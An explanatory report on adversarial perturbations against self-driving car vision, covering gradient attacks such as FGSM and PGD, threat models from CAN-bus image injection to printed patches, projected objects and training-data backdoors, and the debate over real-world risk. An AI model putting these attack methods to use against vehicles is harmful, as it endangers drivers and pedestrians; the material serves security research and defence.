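# Adversarial image perturbations against the cameras of self-driving cars: attackers, mechanisms and evidence

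## How a car's camera image becomes a decision, and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image, meant to make a computer model give a wrong answer about it. The original and altered images usually look the same to a person. The altered image is called an adversarial example, a term Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made hard-to-see changes to a set of photographs, and a well-known image-recognition network then labelled every one an ostrich.

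Self-driving cars, and the driver assistance systems in many ordinary cars, use neural networks to interpret camera images. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training on example images. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane marking and the prediction of other road users' paths among the driving tasks that adversarial examples threaten. Ordinary objects can cause similar errors without an attacker if the training images contained few like them. How far results from photographs on a computer apply to a car on the road depends partly on what the car does with its images.

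### From light to brake command

*SoK*, a survey of vehicle camera security by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), divides the path of a camera image, such as one of a stop sign ahead, into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application.

Light from the sign passes through one or more lenses and lands on the image sensor, a grid of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. The elements register only brightness, so a mosaic of colour filters sits on top of them. In the most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, each block of four elements has one red filter, one blue and two green. Carmakers often use variants in which some elements have clear filters. A readout circuit then converts the measurements into digital values, line by line in many sensors. Automotive sensors tend to achieve a high dynamic range by merging several captures of one scene or by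 putting several light-sensitive elements in each pixel.

The raw data then go to an image signal processor. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) gives a typical sequence. The processor first corrects defective pixels, the black level and shading from the lens. It then fills in the two colours that each filtered element lacks (demosaicing). Next, it corrects colour, removes noise, sharpens the image and applies tone mapping, which keeps detail visible in both bright and dark areas. The processor usually stores each pixel with fewer bits than the sensor delivered, and it may scale, crop or compress the image. Software later in the pipeline uses the finished image to adjust exposure for the next one.

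An attack that changes the sign itself has to survive all of these steps, whereas one that changes the finished digital image skips them. Kühr and colleagues found that security research has mostly studied the physical object and the network's input, and has paid little attention to the processing in between.

The network receives each camera's image as an array of numbers, height by width in pixels, with three colour values per pixel. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes six to eight cameras as typical. Companies differ in which other sensors they use. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* contrasts Tesla's Cybercab, which has eight cameras and no radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), with the cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company that uses several types of sensor.

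*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, divides the remaining steps into three modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects and tracks each one by joining its detections from successive frames into a single object with a position and a speed. Planning locates the car, predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path. Control sends steering, acceleration and braking commands to the car's electronic control units. For the stop sign, the network detects the sign, the tracker confirms it over several frames, the planner sets a stopping point, and the controller works out how hard to brake.

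Each module treats the previous module's output as correct, so an early error can pass through the whole chain. If perception misses a stop sign, the planner has nothing to stop for, and if it reports an object that is not there, the car may brake suddenly. Errors do not always spread this way, because a tracker that has already confirmed the sign may retain it for a frame or two when the network fails to report it.

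### Classifiers, detectors and networks that drive

A classifier gives one label to a whole image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual design, in which the network computes a raw score for each class and a function called softmax converts the scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The class with the highest value becomes the label. A classifier suits tasks such as telling sign types apart after a separate step has cropped the sign from the scene.

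A detector finds the sign. For each image, it returns a list of detections, each with a box around an object, a class and a confidence score. The software normally discards detections whose confidence falls below a threshold. Unlike a classifier, a detector can therefore miss a real object, report one that isn't there, or put the box in the wrong place. It can also be harder to fool than a classifier, because detectors commonly score many overlapping candidate boxes, and an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to push the score of every box that covers it below the threshold.

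The chain of separate modules is the traditional design, but Hu and colleagues describe two families of alternatives. Vision-action models, usually known as end-to-end models, turn sensor input directly into either waypoints, which are the positions the car should reach at set moments, or values for steering, throttle and brake. Vision-language-action models add a language model, which lets the system take instructions and give reasons in words. Some of these models produce the driving commands themselves, while in others a slow language-based part guides a fast planner.

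The industry has not settled on one design. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi build end-to-end networks, while Waymo says purely end-to-end systems fall short of its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a hybrid in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data and quickly outputs objects and their meanings, while a vision-language model handles slower reasoning about complex scenes. Waymo (2026) still presents the same division. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explained the fast component to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* by saying that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car.

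The system's design changes an attacker's target more than the method. A modular system contains an explicit intermediate answer, such as "stop sign, confidence 0.94", which an attacker can try to corrupt and an engineer can check. An end-to-end system may contain no such answer, so the attack has to target the path or the brake value instead. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) characterises end-to-end systems as differentiable from sensor input to trajectory, which means that one can calculate how a tiny change in any pixel would alter the planned path. Most attacks rely on this kind of calculation. The theory is easiest to state for classifiers, for which researchers first developed it.

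### The formal definition

Write the image as x, a long list of pixel values scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and write δ for the perturbation, a list of the same length that says how much to add to each value. Let c* be the correct class and p(c | x) the probability that the network assigns to class c. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, state the two conditions that δ must meet:

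the class c with the highest p(c | x + δ) is not c*, and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The first condition is that the network gets the altered image wrong. In the second, the double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change, and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. Two further requirements often go unstated. The altered values must stay between 0 and 1, or the result is not an image, and the correct answer must stay the same. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that researchers choose budgets small enough to keep the correct answer the same. Without that requirement, repainting a stop sign as a speed limit sign would count as an attack, even though a network that reported a speed limit would be right.

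Szegedy and colleagues had instead picked a wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. An attack is targeted if it aims for a chosen wrong label and untargeted if it accepts any wrong label, which is easier. On a road the difference could be large. An untargeted attack might make the classifier label a stop sign as a yield sign, and the car would still slow down.

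### Three ways of measuring a change

We can picture δ as a pixel mask, an array the size of the image that records which pixels change and by how much. The three common norms each restrict the mask differently.

The L∞ norm (pronounced "L-infinity") is the size of the largest entry in the mask. A limit on this norm lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so limiting it restricts the total change but lets the attacker spread that change across the image or concentrate it in one place. The L0 norm is the number of changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. Under an L0 limit, most of the mask is zero, and the few remaining pixels can take any value. A sticker on a sign is closest to this case, although its pixels are grouped together.

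The usual L∞ budget for small test images is 8/255. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value move up or down by as many as eight steps, about 3 per cent of the range. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the benchmark of Croce and colleagues uses 4/255. Carlini and Wagner made a standard ImageNet classifier fail with an even smaller change, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is a single step on the scale.

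An ε means little unless one knows which norm it belongs to. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, measure 32 by 32 pixels, which with three colours makes 3,072 values. The benchmark's L2 budget of 0.5 for these images is enough to change every value by a little over two steps out of 255, or a single value by half the length of the scale. A mask that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times that budget.

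None of the three norms measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede. Hardly anyone would notice if a whole photograph were brightened by eight steps or shifted sideways by one pixel, but the brightening stays within the L∞ budget while the shift can exceed it at every sharp edge. Researchers keep using the norms because they are simple and allow comparison between studies.

### How to compute a perturbation

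Attacking a network uses the same kind of calculation as training it. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the network's answer is, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and instead calculates whether the loss would rise or fall, and how steeply, if each pixel became slightly brighter. The results, one per pixel value, form the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

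Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓ J the gradient. The sign function keeps only whether the gradient is positive or negative at each pixel. The method therefore brightens or darkens each pixel by the full budget, whichever raises the loss. Ignoring the gradient's size is the right choice under an L∞ limit. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, each pixel adds to the loss separately, and adds the most when it changes as much as the budget permits.

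In a simplified example, a model multiplies three pixels by the weights 2, −3 and 1 and adds up the results. A score above zero means "stop sign" and a score below zero means "no stop sign". The gradient of this score with respect to the pixels is the list of weights. To lower the score, the attacker therefore subtracts 0.1 from the first and third pixels, which have positive weights, and adds 0.1 to the second, which has a negative weight.

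| Pixel | Weight | Value before | Contribution before | Value after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score | | | +0.5 | | −0.1 |

The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, from +0.5 to −0.1, and the label flips. Of the eight ways to move all three pixels up or down by 0.1, only this one takes the score below zero. Moving all three up changes nothing, because 2 − 3 + 1 is zero. The drop equals the budget times the sum of the weights' sizes. That sum grows with the number of pixels, and real images have many.

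In the same model, the smallest change that flips the label depends on the norm. Under L∞, the label flips once every pixel moves by a little more than 0.083. Under L2, the smallest change has a size of about 0.134 and moves the heavily weighted second pixel most. Under L0, changing one pixel is enough, since raising the second from 0.4 to 0.57 flips the label.

The one-step method is exact for a model this simple. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a similarly simple classifier for distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits because they are almost purely black and white. Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original image becomes a less reliable guide as the image moves further from it.

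The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent, the centre of their work:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The image after t steps is xₜ, L is the loss, and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel starts at 120, the budget is eight brightness levels, and each step raises the pixel by three. The first two steps take it to 123 and then 126. The third would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. The one-step method is the special case with a single step equal to the whole budget.

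An iterated search could still get stuck on a mediocre solution. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of five images. The searches ended at quite different altered images, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss.

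Both methods remain in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the projected method as the standard benchmark attack, and many later attacks on detectors and driving models keep its core but change the loss or the permitted mask. Both methods need the gradient, and calculating it directly requires the network's weights, which an attacker standing beside a road would not normally have.

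### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation δ within the attacker's budget. The definition requires every δ because an attacker needs only one that works.

Croce and colleagues point out that calculating a network's exact robustness to every permitted δ is intractable in general, even for very small networks. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might cause more errors but cannot undo those already found. Weak or badly tuned attacks have made many defences look better than they were, so the RobustBench leaderboard uses a fixed ensemble named AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in sequence, two of them variants of the projected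 gradient method, and uses each attack only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

Salvatore and colleagues report a conventionally trained network that labels 94.78 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0 per cent at 8/255. Networks trained on adversarial examples have higher robust accuracy. In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues reached 46 per cent against their strongest attacks. The most robust model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) for the same images and budget reaches 75.28 per cent, with 93.6 per cent on unaltered images. Attacks have become stronger since 2017, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference between these figures. An attacker with full access to the *VanillaBench* model can still make it fail on roughly one image in four, most of which it would otherwise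 label correctly.

These are tiny images with ten possible labels. ImageNet's photographs are closer to what a car's camera produces. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.69 per cent, with half the perturbation budget.

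## What an attacker can change, know and want

The robust accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet apply to an attacker who can read the network's weights and alter every pixel of the finished image. Someone who sticks a poster to a road sign can do neither. A threat model specifies what the attacker can change, what they know about the system and what they want the car to do. A success rate means little without a threat model, yet many studies don't state one. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) often had to infer the threat model from the description of the algorithm.

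### From pixels to training data

Attackers can be ordered by what they change, from the pixel values that reach the network to the data that trained it. A norm bound suits only attackers who edit pixels directly, since the others face different limits.

**Pixels in the data stream.** This attacker intercepts the image between the camera and the network and adds δ to it, which requires access to the car's software or internal network. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) mentions malicious software updates and compromised wireless devices as possible routes. Physics doesn't limit the size of δ here, but the attacker keeps it small so that people or software checking the images find nothing odd. Time is a stricter limit. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) assumes that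 an intruder cannot capture a frame, alter it and send it on before the car's computer needs it, so its attacker works from the previous frame. The attack changes nothing outside the car, so the driver can notice only what the car does.

**A few pixels.** With the same access, an attacker can alter only a small part of the frame. The L0 norm measures this limit by counting the altered pixels, which may look wrong to anyone who views the video. Peri and Wool replaced a band covering less than a tenth of the frame, and in another test inserted only a traffic sign. A standard object detector recognised the false signs as traffic signs. Strictly speaking, these were not adversarial examples, because the detector correctly identified what the altered frame showed.

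**A patch in the scene.** An attacker using a patch doesn't need access to the car, only to a place that its camera will pass. The patch must be printable or displayable and work from a range of distances and angles. People can see it, so attackers disguise it. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe road patches by Sato and colleagues that resemble dirt, and a pattern by Guo and colleagues that passes for an advertisement on the back of a truck. Zhou and colleagues object that a driver would easily notice the truck. *Beyond Crash* (2026) replaces the print with a screen on the back of the attacker's car, so the pattern can change as both cars drive.

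Some attackers change how the camera captures an object without altering the object itself. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) collects several examples. In one, a mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then labelled as 80 km/h. In another, flickering LEDs exploited the sensor's line-by-line readout to put stripes in the image. People beside the sign could see neither the flicker nor the stripes. Attackers can also interfere with the camera's electronics. *AD²* (2026) tests an electromagnetic attack that leaves coloured strips in the picture. These attackers usually need a line of sight or a position close to the car, and they are limited by power, aim and timing. Daylight and distance weaken a projected pattern, and anyone nearby can see a projected pedestrian.

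**An unusual but unaltered object.** Khan and colleagues give a separate class to physical objects that are "not necessarily designed to be adversarial", such as traffic cones, cardboard and cargo on a roof. The attacker only has to choose an existing object and put it in view, without tuning any pixel values. A driver would see only an ordinary object, such as a loaded roof rack. Such an object can also mislead the camera system by accident, and *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) calls an input from outside the training distribution an "unintentional attack".

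**The training data.** Poisoning takes privileged access to the dataset or to the process that collects it. Gupta and Passerone write the poisoned set as

D′ = D ∪ Δ, with |Δ| ≤ ε

Here D is the original data and Δ is the set of injected, altered or mislabelled samples. The budget ε is now a number of training samples instead of a change in brightness. If the attacker plants a backdoor, the network behaves normally until the trigger appears, so a developer who tests it on ordinary images may not notice the backdoor.

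This order does not rank attacks by difficulty. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider attacks from outside the car the easiest to mount and attacks on training data the hardest. Zhou and colleagues likewise rate physical attackers as weak and attackers with malware as strong, but they add that malware could reach a whole fleet, while a physical attack affects one vehicle. According to Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, defenders usually have the advantage against digital attacks, but attackers have more room to act covertly in the physical world.

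### Steering from inside the data stream

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) studies how an attacker could affect a car's steering by sending images over its internal network. This network, the CAN bus, carries messages between electronic control units, small computers that run functions such as the engine and the brakes. The study assumes that the attacker has taken over at least one unit and that the bus does not authenticate messages, so this unit can send images as if they came from the camera. It also assumes that the attacker knows everything about the neural network that steers the car.

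The researchers trained two networks on a public driving dataset of 33,608 images, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, to choose between left, straight and right. They then took 300 images and computed a perturbation towards each of the two wrong directions, making 600 attacks per network. Each attack solved this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ + c · max(0, Z_other(x + δ) − Z_t(x + δ))

Z_t is the network's raw score for the direction the attacker wants, and Z_other is the highest raw score among the other directions. The second term falls to zero once the wanted direction has the highest score, after which only the size of δ matters. The constant c balances the two terms.

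For the smaller network, an L2 distance of 0.82 was enough for every attack to succeed. A colour image of this size has 49,152 values, so a change of 0.82 spread evenly is slightly less than one brightness step out of 255 per value. The larger network required 121.01. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as the study states, that would move the average value by more than half the brightness range. But Chernikova and colleagues describe the altered images as very similar to the originals, so the two figures may not be on the same scale. Either way, the 0.82 figure comes from one small network and can't be assumed to hold for steering networks in general.

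The attack had less effect when the smaller network predicted a steering angle instead of a direction. Across 100 images, the median attack multiplied the squared error by 2.4, although for a tenth of the images the factor exceeded 20. In the example shown, the predicted angle moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. All of these were stored images, and none was used to steer a car.

An attacker who controls a unit on the CAN bus may have simpler options than perturbing the camera image. If the bus does not authenticate messages, they could send false steering or braking commands. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) compared both approaches on small research vehicles. Overwriting the network's output shifted the steering by 0.72 on the vehicle's own scale and added 2.1 per cent to processing time. Perturbing the camera image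 by projected gradient descent shifted it by 0.42, increased processing time by 3,360 per cent and cut the frame rate by more than two thirds. The perturbation was also not subtle, since its stated budget corresponds to about 57 brightness steps out of 255.

Zhou and colleagues accept that some of their attackers could alter the commands directly, but argue that the driver or the automatic emergency brake might respond sooner to this than to a camera attack. In simulations that included both safeguards, their camera attack still succeeded 82.6 per cent of the time. Peri and Wool point out that modern cars protect the CAN bus with filtering gateways, and that stopping a car safely by direct command requires coordinating the brakes, gears and engine. A thief who wants the cargo could instead insert a stop sign into the video so that the car stops itself.

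These replies are better arguments for tampering with the camera stream than for keeping the change imperceptible. Peri and Wool's thief, for example, inserts a whole sign. A tiny perturbation is worth the extra work mainly if a person or a program inspects the images, and Chernikova and colleagues give human viewers and anomaly-detection software as their reasons for stealth.

### What the attacker knows

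A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, so the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent work unchanged. Such access is sometimes realistic. Zhou and colleagues attacked OpenPilot, a driver assistance system whose source code is public, and suggest that an attacker could also buy or rent a car that runs the same software as the victim's and reverse-engineer that software.

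Without the weights, an attacker who can submit images and read the resulting scores can estimate the gradient. The simplest way is to raise one pixel value slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the losses:

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

J is the loss, h is a small step, and eᵢ is a mask that is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. Estimating the gradient for one image from the steering study would take 98,304 queries, so practical methods test random combinations of pixels instead. Gupta and Passerone call these attacks score-based. A decision-based attack uses only the final label. It can start from an image the network already gets wrong and move it towards the original while the answer stays wrong. Both kinds need many answers from the target, which a passing car does not provide.

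The attacker in *AD²* cannot query the target. Such an attacker trains or obtains a surrogate model, computes the perturbation on it with white-box methods, and relies on the perturbation transferring to the target. Using several surrogates can make transfer more likely, because a perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Only a test on the car itself can show whether the attack transfers to a given commercial system.

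Studies use the labels differently. Khan and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who knows the architecture but not the weights. In *Beyond Crash*, a grey-box attacker may also have the weights or a similar model, but cannot see the victim's live outputs or planned route. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues therefore rate knowledge of the network separately from knowledge of the rest of the car. Most of the attacks they reviewed are white-box for the network and black-box for the rest of the car, and only four papers treat the network as a black box. They doubt that the white-box attacks would happen in practice unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close surrogate.

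### One perturbation for many images

A perturbation computed for one image may have little effect on the next, and a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds. Chernikova and colleagues needed about 5 seconds to compute the perturbation for each image with their smaller network and 25 seconds with the larger. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in 5 seconds. Changing a single frame may also not be enough. Peri and Wool estimate that a false stop sign must persist for about 2.5 seconds to stop a car, which is 75 frames at 30 frames per second.

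A universal perturbation avoids the need to start again for each frame. It is a single δ that works on most images in a set X. For a network f that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, Zhang and colleagues define it by the condition

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| > t for most x in X, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where t is the smallest error that counts as a success. To find δ, they add up the attack's loss over all the frames of a driving video and follow the gradient of the sum. A change that helps on one frame but hurts on many others therefore loses out. Their method attacks steering and acceleration together, and it keeps adjusting the weight of each so that neither dominates the search.

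The tests used 14 urban videos and three driving networks. The average steering error was 29.2 degrees for one network, 25.6 for another and only 3.54 for the third. The reported error exceeded 3.5 degrees on 96.3 per cent of images, which can hardly be true of the third network, given its average. The attack was white-box and ran on recorded video, so a wrong steering angle never changed the next frame. The perturbation is universal only across the frames of one drive, not across all the roads a car might use.

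A printed patch has to be universal too, because the print stays the same while its size and position in the image change. An attacker can instead keep updating the perturbation. Zhou and colleagues adapt theirs to the position and size of the vehicle ahead. They also choose when to attack, because making a car accelerate isn't dangerous if the road ahead is empty. Attacks timed this way caused 28.6 times as many hazards as attacks timed at random.

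### What the attacker wants

The attacker's goal determines the loss they optimise. A hiding attack lowers the detector's confidence in a real object, and an appearing attack raises its confidence in an absent one. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite a traffic cone that Cao and colleagues 3D-printed, which both camera and lidar missed, and pedestrians and signs that Nassi and colleagues projected, which cars responded to as if they were real. A misclassification attack keeps the detection but changes its label. Yan and colleagues, for example, used a laser to make a network misidentify the colour of a traffic light.

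Some attackers want the car to misjudge where an object is rather than what it is. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the vehicle in front, relies on estimates of that vehicle's distance and speed. Zhou and colleagues argue that changing the vehicle's label or confidence will not necessarily cause a dangerous acceleration, so they attack the two estimates directly. Khan and colleagues describe "move-in, move-out" attacks, which shift a tracked object's box so that it appears to enter or leave the car's lane. The attacker in *Beyond Crash* wants to hijack the victim's car, sending it along a wrong path without crashing it.

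An attacker may want only to delay the car's response, which does not require the vision system to give any particular wrong answer. SlowTrack, by Ma and colleagues, makes the system detect many objects that are not there, so the tracker takes longer to process each frame and the car reacts to a scene that has already changed. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that the attack caused crashes in 95 per cent of attempts.

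### What the 2026 reviews count

From 124 candidate papers, Khan and colleagues selected 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025 and sorted them into 20 attack vectors. Of these studies, 41 manipulate the sensor's input, and only 15 include real-world tests. These totals include attacks on other sensors besides cameras. The review lists 17 studies that attack cameras alone, 17 that attack lidar, 7 that attack radar and 7 that attack the fusion of several sensors.

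Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues required more evidence, keeping only papers that report an attack on a neural network and a resulting failure of the whole vehicle. Of the 9,748 papers their search returned, 21 qualified, 18 on cars and three on drones. They sorted these by 12 categories, such as the attacker's knowledge and the system-level result. Their rules exclude work tested only on stored images, such as the steering study by Chernikova and colleagues. Twelve of the papers assume an attacker outside the vehicle, six an attacker who alters the network's input from inside, and three an attacker with access to the training data. (One paper appears in two groups and one in none.) Most of the experiments took place in simulators. The taxonomy is dated 2026, but the search ended in January 2024, so it misses more than two years of work.

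The table gives one attacker for each level of access.

| What the attacker touches | Example | What they need to know | What they want | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the data stream | A compromised control unit alters images on their way to the steering network | The network's weights | A wrong steering direction | Chernikova and colleagues |
| A few pixels | An intruder on the internal network inserts a stop sign into the video | How the car transmits video | A gentle stop, to rob the cargo | Peri and Wool |
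| A patch in the scene | A car in front shows a changing pattern on a rear screen | The weights, or a surrogate model | Control over where the victim drives | *Beyond Crash* |
| The light or lens | Someone projects a pedestrian onto the road | Nothing about the network's internals | Unnecessary braking | Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues |
| An unaltered object | Someone places cones or cardboard where the car will pass | Which objects the network handles badly | A missed or misplaced object | Khan and colleagues |
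| The training data | An insider plants images that make a traffic cone a trigger | How the developer collects and labels data | A lane error whenever the cone appears | Khan and colleagues |

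## Three views of how serious the threat is

Researchers disagree about how much danger these attackers pose to cars on public roads. Some think the threat is already real, others think it is mostly confined to the laboratory, and a third group thinks cars have a more fundamental problem with situations that their training data barely cover. These groups overlap, and some of the best evidence for the second view comes from researchers who consider the threat real.

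### The case that the threat is live

Many vehicle-security researchers consider the threat serious. Their argument has four premises: neural networks in general are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, anyone can exploit this cheaply with printed material, a pattern computed on a copy of the network also works on the real car, and all cars of one model run the same network. If all four hold, one working pattern endangers every car that runs the network.

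The first premise has wide support. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers, describes today's AI algorithms, especially deep learning, as generally vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Yan and Yin call adversarial examples "a huge risk" for automated driving. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats them as the main threat to automated vehicles because most perception systems rely on deep learning.

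*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, adds that developers cannot patch the weakness as they would a programming mistake. A network learns its patterns from a finite set of images, while an attacker can invent unlimited variations, so the attacker has a built-in advantage.

According to the Belfer Center report, an attack on a stop sign can be made with $1.50 worth of tape. People are so used to graffiti and worn signs that they may ignore the tape. An attack that looks like vandalism is also easy to deny. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic signs, lists high efficacy, repeatability, low cost and stealth as the properties that give a physical attack the most impact.

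The third premise, that attacks transfer from a surrogate model, matters for cars whose software is secret. According to the Belfer Center report, an attacker can train the surrogate on the same dataset as the car's network, or on a similar one they have compiled. The attacker in *Beyond Crash* works out the likely design of the driving system from the car's make and model and from public information.

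The fourth premise is an old idea in computer security. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) uses its title phrase for a flaw that breaks every system of one kind. A burglar has to pick mechanical locks one at a time, but a flaw in an electronic hotel lock can let him open every door with that design. The essay also uses cars as an example, though it does not discuss camera images. Self-driving cars might be far safer than human drivers until someone finds such a flaw. The essay assumes that attackers then exploit the flaw until someone fixes it. If the Belfer Center report is right that nobody can fix the flaw that adversarial images exploit, the danger lasts much longer.

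The comparison is limited because a poster, unlike malware, affects only the cars that pass it. The design is easy to copy, but someone still has to put up each copy.

Much of the argument rests on the third premise, because a shared network can multiply the effect of an attack only if the attack works in the first place. Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self Driving Cars* (2017) reported a well-known experiment in which stickers made a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The researchers had trained the network themselves, and wrote that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars".

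People who think the threat is current reply that reassurances of this kind have not lasted. Shen and colleagues point to a 2017 paper in which researchers saw no need to worry about attacks on object detection in cars. The following year, two papers demonstrated such attacks in the physical world.

People who hold this view can still accept that a fooled network does not always cause a crash. Shen and colleagues stress that an error in one component need not affect the whole car, for example when the missed object is still far away. They take the risk seriously partly because cars are heavy, move fast and share public space. The Joint Research Centre accepts that attacks may be hard to carry out, and notes that the successful ones on commercial vehicles took place in controlled environments.

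### The case that it mostly stays in the laboratory

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles, while a perturbation works only from some of them. A majority vote over recent frames would then outweigh the occasional error. They concluded that adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions.

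Five months later, three of the four authors weakened their own case. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented physical objects that fooled detectors, although the perturbations had to be large.

The majority vote also depends on errors being independent from one frame to the next. If a network has an independent 30 per cent chance of missing a sign in each of nine frames, the majority is wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. But voting doesn't help when one pattern fools the network in all nine frames. Lu and colleagues themselves observed that a detector's ordinary errors are "quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent".

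Besides voting, an attack may have to get past other sensors that detect the object, a tracker that keeps a record of it, and a planner that can still respond safely. The survey *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds that combining different types of sensor makes it significantly harder for an attack on just one to succeed. It adds that tracking often corrects brief faults, but that sustained errors force the car into repeated wrong decisions. Researchers had evaluated only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines sensors, so for most published attacks nobody has shown whether combining sensors would stop them.

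The remaining argument is about attackers' motives. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that a saboteur could knock the stop sign over instead, and that self-driving cars must cope with missing signs anyway. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped to invent the fast gradient sign method. They mainly criticise research on defences against tiny perturbations. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example.

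Gilmer and colleagues call object detection "extremely brittle" and suggest that researchers work on errors that arise naturally, such as a detector missing one object because another has moved in the background. They also concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may stay in use longer.

Two later papers make the same point about attackers' motives across machine learning in general. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) says that evidence from real incidents shows attackers using simpler methods. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

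The laboratory view could be right even if some of these arguments fail, because an attack has to get past every barrier, and one reliable barrier would stop it. But a barrier that stops most errors is less reassuring against an attacker than against random errors, because an attacker can search for the ones that get through.

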